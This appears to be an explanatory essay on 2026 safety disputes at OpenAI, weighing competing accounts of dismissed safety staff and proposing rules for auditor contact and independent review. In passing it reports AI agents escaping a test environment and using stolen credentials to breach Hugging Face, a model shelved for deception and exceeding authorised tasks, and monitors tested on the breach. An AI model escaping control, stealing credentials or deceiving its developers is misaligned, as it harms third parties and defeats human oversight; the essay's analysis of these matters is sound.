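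If nobody uses the model in such an attack within six months, that will be very weak evidence about who was right, because even the safeguards lead put the chance of that outcome at 98%. The extra testing will provide better evidence. If testers find a reliable way past the safeguards by early February, the reviewers can reconsider the release before anyone has been hurt, and the safeguards lead will have some evidence that the objection was sound. If testers find nothing, managers should not treat that as proof of a false alarm, because the safeguards lead gave that result a 40% chance.

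## Safety disputes at OpenAI in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive and three safety researchers. All four dispute the company's account of why. OpenAI also shelved a new model that had done badly in the company's safety tests, which is fairly good evidence that a safety finding can outweigh other considerations there. The dismissals are much harder to interpret because the company has kept most of its evidence private, possibly for legitimate reasons.

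### The executive who opposed adult mode

In February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive who opposed its plan for an adult mode, which would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to the American radio station KFGO.

Someone can be right about a product and still treat a colleague badly, and an employer can use a weak complaint to get rid of a critic. OpenAI had to take a discrimination complaint seriously whoever it was about, because otherwise employees could protect themselves from complaints by opposing a launch. But the company could hardly publish the details without exposing the colleague, so outsiders have only an accusation and a denial.

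The dates in the files would help someone with access to them judge whether the executive was punished for objecting to adult mode. If the colleague complained before the executive objected, retaliation is less likely, though managers might still have punished the executive more harshly because of the objection. If the complaint came later and was handled by the people whose launch the executive had opposed, there would be more reason to suspect retaliation.

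At about the same time, at least four senior figures publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans and explained her reasons in the *New York Times*. People who resign can give their own reasons, but the executive and her employer gave competing explanations for her departure.

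### An unheeded warning and a failed test

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Two employees had reportedly told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

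That account comes from a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October, citing the *New York Times*. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI tried its new monitors on a replay of the breach and that they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the two employees' warning had merit, although a breach is easier to catch when you already know what it looked like. A written answer to the warning would show whether the executives had considered the danger as well as the schedule.

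Safety concerns had more influence in September. Reuters reported on the 28th that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

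OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and its head of safety publicly explained why. It is unclear whether any of the company's leaders wanted to release the model anyway, so the decision may have been easy. The company also seems to have lost little by it, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The tests also made it easier to object, because a tester who reports that a model missed an existing standard risks little of their own reputation. But a company can take failed tests seriously and still dismiss people who say the tests are too weak. The two employees who complained about monitoring had no failed test to cite, only their judgment that the company wasn't looking closely enough.

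### Three dismissals in October

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent audit. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September, a letter released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) said that new reporting and research suggested OpenAI might have limited the audit.

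On 1 October, days after the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. It said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company later described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not link the firings to METR or to Hugging Face.

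The three published a four-page letter on 8 October, and each posted a separate explanation:

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, in the researcher's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was the way he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it |
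| Balesni | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests | He had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the letter |

The letter also denied that the three had told the news site The Information about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra. It argued that abrupt terminations like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized", and that the way people were discussing the firings had made current employees afraid to speak. The three worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or reducing outside auditors' access.

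OpenAI replied the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it acted after "a thorough investigation". The fear that OpenAI would drop METR has not come true, since METR is part of the pilot of outside assessments that began in November. The concern about access looks more justified, given how restrictive the pilot appeared.

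Later in October, it emerged that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. According to Constantin, the chats had disappearing messages turned on. People often use that setting for ordinary privacy, so it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. But it could prevent both OpenAI and the researchers from proving what was or wasn't shared.

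### When dissent is also a breach

The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Both could be true. An employee might delete every secret from a document and still break a rule that requires permission before sending it. Reading an executive's email without authorisation could also break the rules, even if no information was shared outside the company.

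Wang's case might be the easiest to check. A dated request to IT would support her explanation of why she still had access, and a log could show which messages she opened and when. Korbak's case is more difficult because his job required him to give METR, an outside auditor, information about an embarrassing incident. He had duties to both METR and OpenAI, and reasonable people could disagree about how much he should have shared.

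OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported an earlier set of dismissals. One of the researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. In his account, relayed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *OpenAI #8*), he had first removed the confidential information, and the company objected only to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028. This is only his side of the story, but OpenAI had two years' notice that people disagreed about whether an employee could share a redacted document.

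Later that year, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). This would give a company the chance to fix a problem privately first, but the company and the employee will often disagree about whether the other processes have failed.

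The House Democrats went further and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A promise that broad would be hard to keep because it would cover someone who shared a file explaining exactly how the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a file could help someone repeat the attack, so OpenAI has good reason to control who receives it, even if the sender means well.

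California's law would probably not have settled the matter either, because it does not cover disclosures to independent evaluators like METR. A researcher who had raised the same danger with a manager could still claim that OpenAI was punishing that earlier warning, and the dispute would again be about the company's motive.

### Was it retaliation?

The dismissals were retaliation if OpenAI would have been more lenient about the same conduct by people who had not raised concerns or helped an outside auditor. Finding a real violation would not rule out retaliation, because a company can enforce a rule more strictly against critics than against others.

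The timing partly supports the researchers' account. OpenAI fired them about a month after METR's report, and two of the three had worked on the investigation. Korbak also says he never received a written reason, which is surprising after an investigation the company calls thorough.

But employees who work with outside auditors also have more chances to break rules about sharing information. Suppose 100 of a company's 5,000 employees regularly send material to outsiders, and each has a 3% chance of breaking the rules in a year, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. They would be 2% of the staff but commit about 38% of the violations. Even if the company enforced its rules fairly, it would be normal for dismissals to be somewhat concentrated among them.

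The shelving of GPT-6.1 counts against the idea that OpenAI was ignoring safety that autumn, but a company can accept its own test results and still resent employees who are candid with outsiders. On the public evidence, neither side's account of the motive is clearly more likely.

### Did it make people less willing to speak?

The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for every one of them. Colleagues cannot see the investigation either, so they have to guess whether the dismissals were justified. Like staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they will decide whether to raise concerns based on the consequences they expect.

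Suppose an employee thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth but sees a 30% chance that the firings were retaliation. If they were, the employee sees a 10% chance of losing their own job for raising a concern, so the overall chance is 3%. In the threshold model, suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and losing the job as a loss of 50. The risk of dismissal adds an expected loss of 1.5 to speaking up, whether or not the concern is sound. With a good decision record and the same blame for a miss as before, the employee's threshold for giving a warning rises from 27% to 68%.

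The numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly small suspicion can silence someone who mostly trusts the company. Vague explanations make this worse. If OpenAI had said that a researcher sent a particular type of file to a particular type of recipient, others would know what to avoid. When they know only that the case involved "sensitive information", the safest response is to say less to every outsider, including auditors the company has hired. Wang made a similar point when she warned colleagues that they could be next "without being told why".

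There is little direct evidence of how staff reacted. The letter's claim that they were afraid comes from three people who had already left and had an interest in the dispute, though they may well have heard from former colleagues. The lively debate that Mills's sources described in November is evidence against a general silence, but people might argue freely in a meeting and still be much more careful with METR.

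Departures are not a good measure, since some came well before the October firings. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed four senior people who had left jobs in safety, alignment or ethics at OpenAI by mid-August. An anonymous survey would be more useful, particularly if it asked whether people had recently kept a concern from a manager or an outside evaluator. OpenAI could compare the answers with any earlier survey that used the same questions.

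### What a rule on outside contact could settle

Before METR began its audit, OpenAI could have given the staff involved a page of rules, signed by both organisations:

- Named employees can answer METR's questions about the incident without asking permission each time.
- They need approval for listed items, such as unreleased model details and working attack methods. A security officer must answer within two working days and give a written reason for any refusal.
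- They use a channel that keeps messages, and do not discuss the audit with METR on personal apps.
- METR can see how many requests the company refused and say so in its report.

Under these rules, much of the dispute over Korbak would be about whether he had sent a listed item without approval or used the wrong channel. The record of refusals matters because OpenAI could otherwise use the approval process to withhold information from an audit. The record would also help answer complaints like the one in the Senate letter.

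The company would need a separate rule for informal contact with people at other organisations, such as Greenblatt. The rule might let staff discuss published research freely but require approval to share internal documents, even redacted ones. Some researchers would find this too strict, but they would at least know the rule before they sent anything. None of these rules would have helped with Wang's email access or the executive's dismissal in February.

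### What an independent reviewer could settle

Someone outside the company could review any proposed dismissal of a person whose job includes safety review or who has recently raised a safety concern. This reviewer would read the evidence, hear from the employee and find out whether the employee had criticized the managers who wanted the dismissal. OpenAI could protect its secrets during the review by suspending the employee's access while keeping them on full pay.

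The most useful evidence would be how the company had treated similar violations. Suppose it had fired only 20% of the other employees who broke the same rule. If three safety researchers each had the same 20% chance of being fired, and the company decided each case separately, it would fire all three less than 1% of the time. The three might have committed more serious violations or acted together, but the reviewer could check that.

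The reviewer could then publish a few sentences on whether there was a violation and whether the penalty matched earlier cases. In February's case, the company could have used this to defend its decision, if it was fair, without identifying the colleague who complained. In October's, the remaining staff would have learned whether they had reason to worry. Staff would be more likely to believe the reviewer if the board made the appointment for a fixed term and the executives who approved the dismissal could not end the reviewer's contract.
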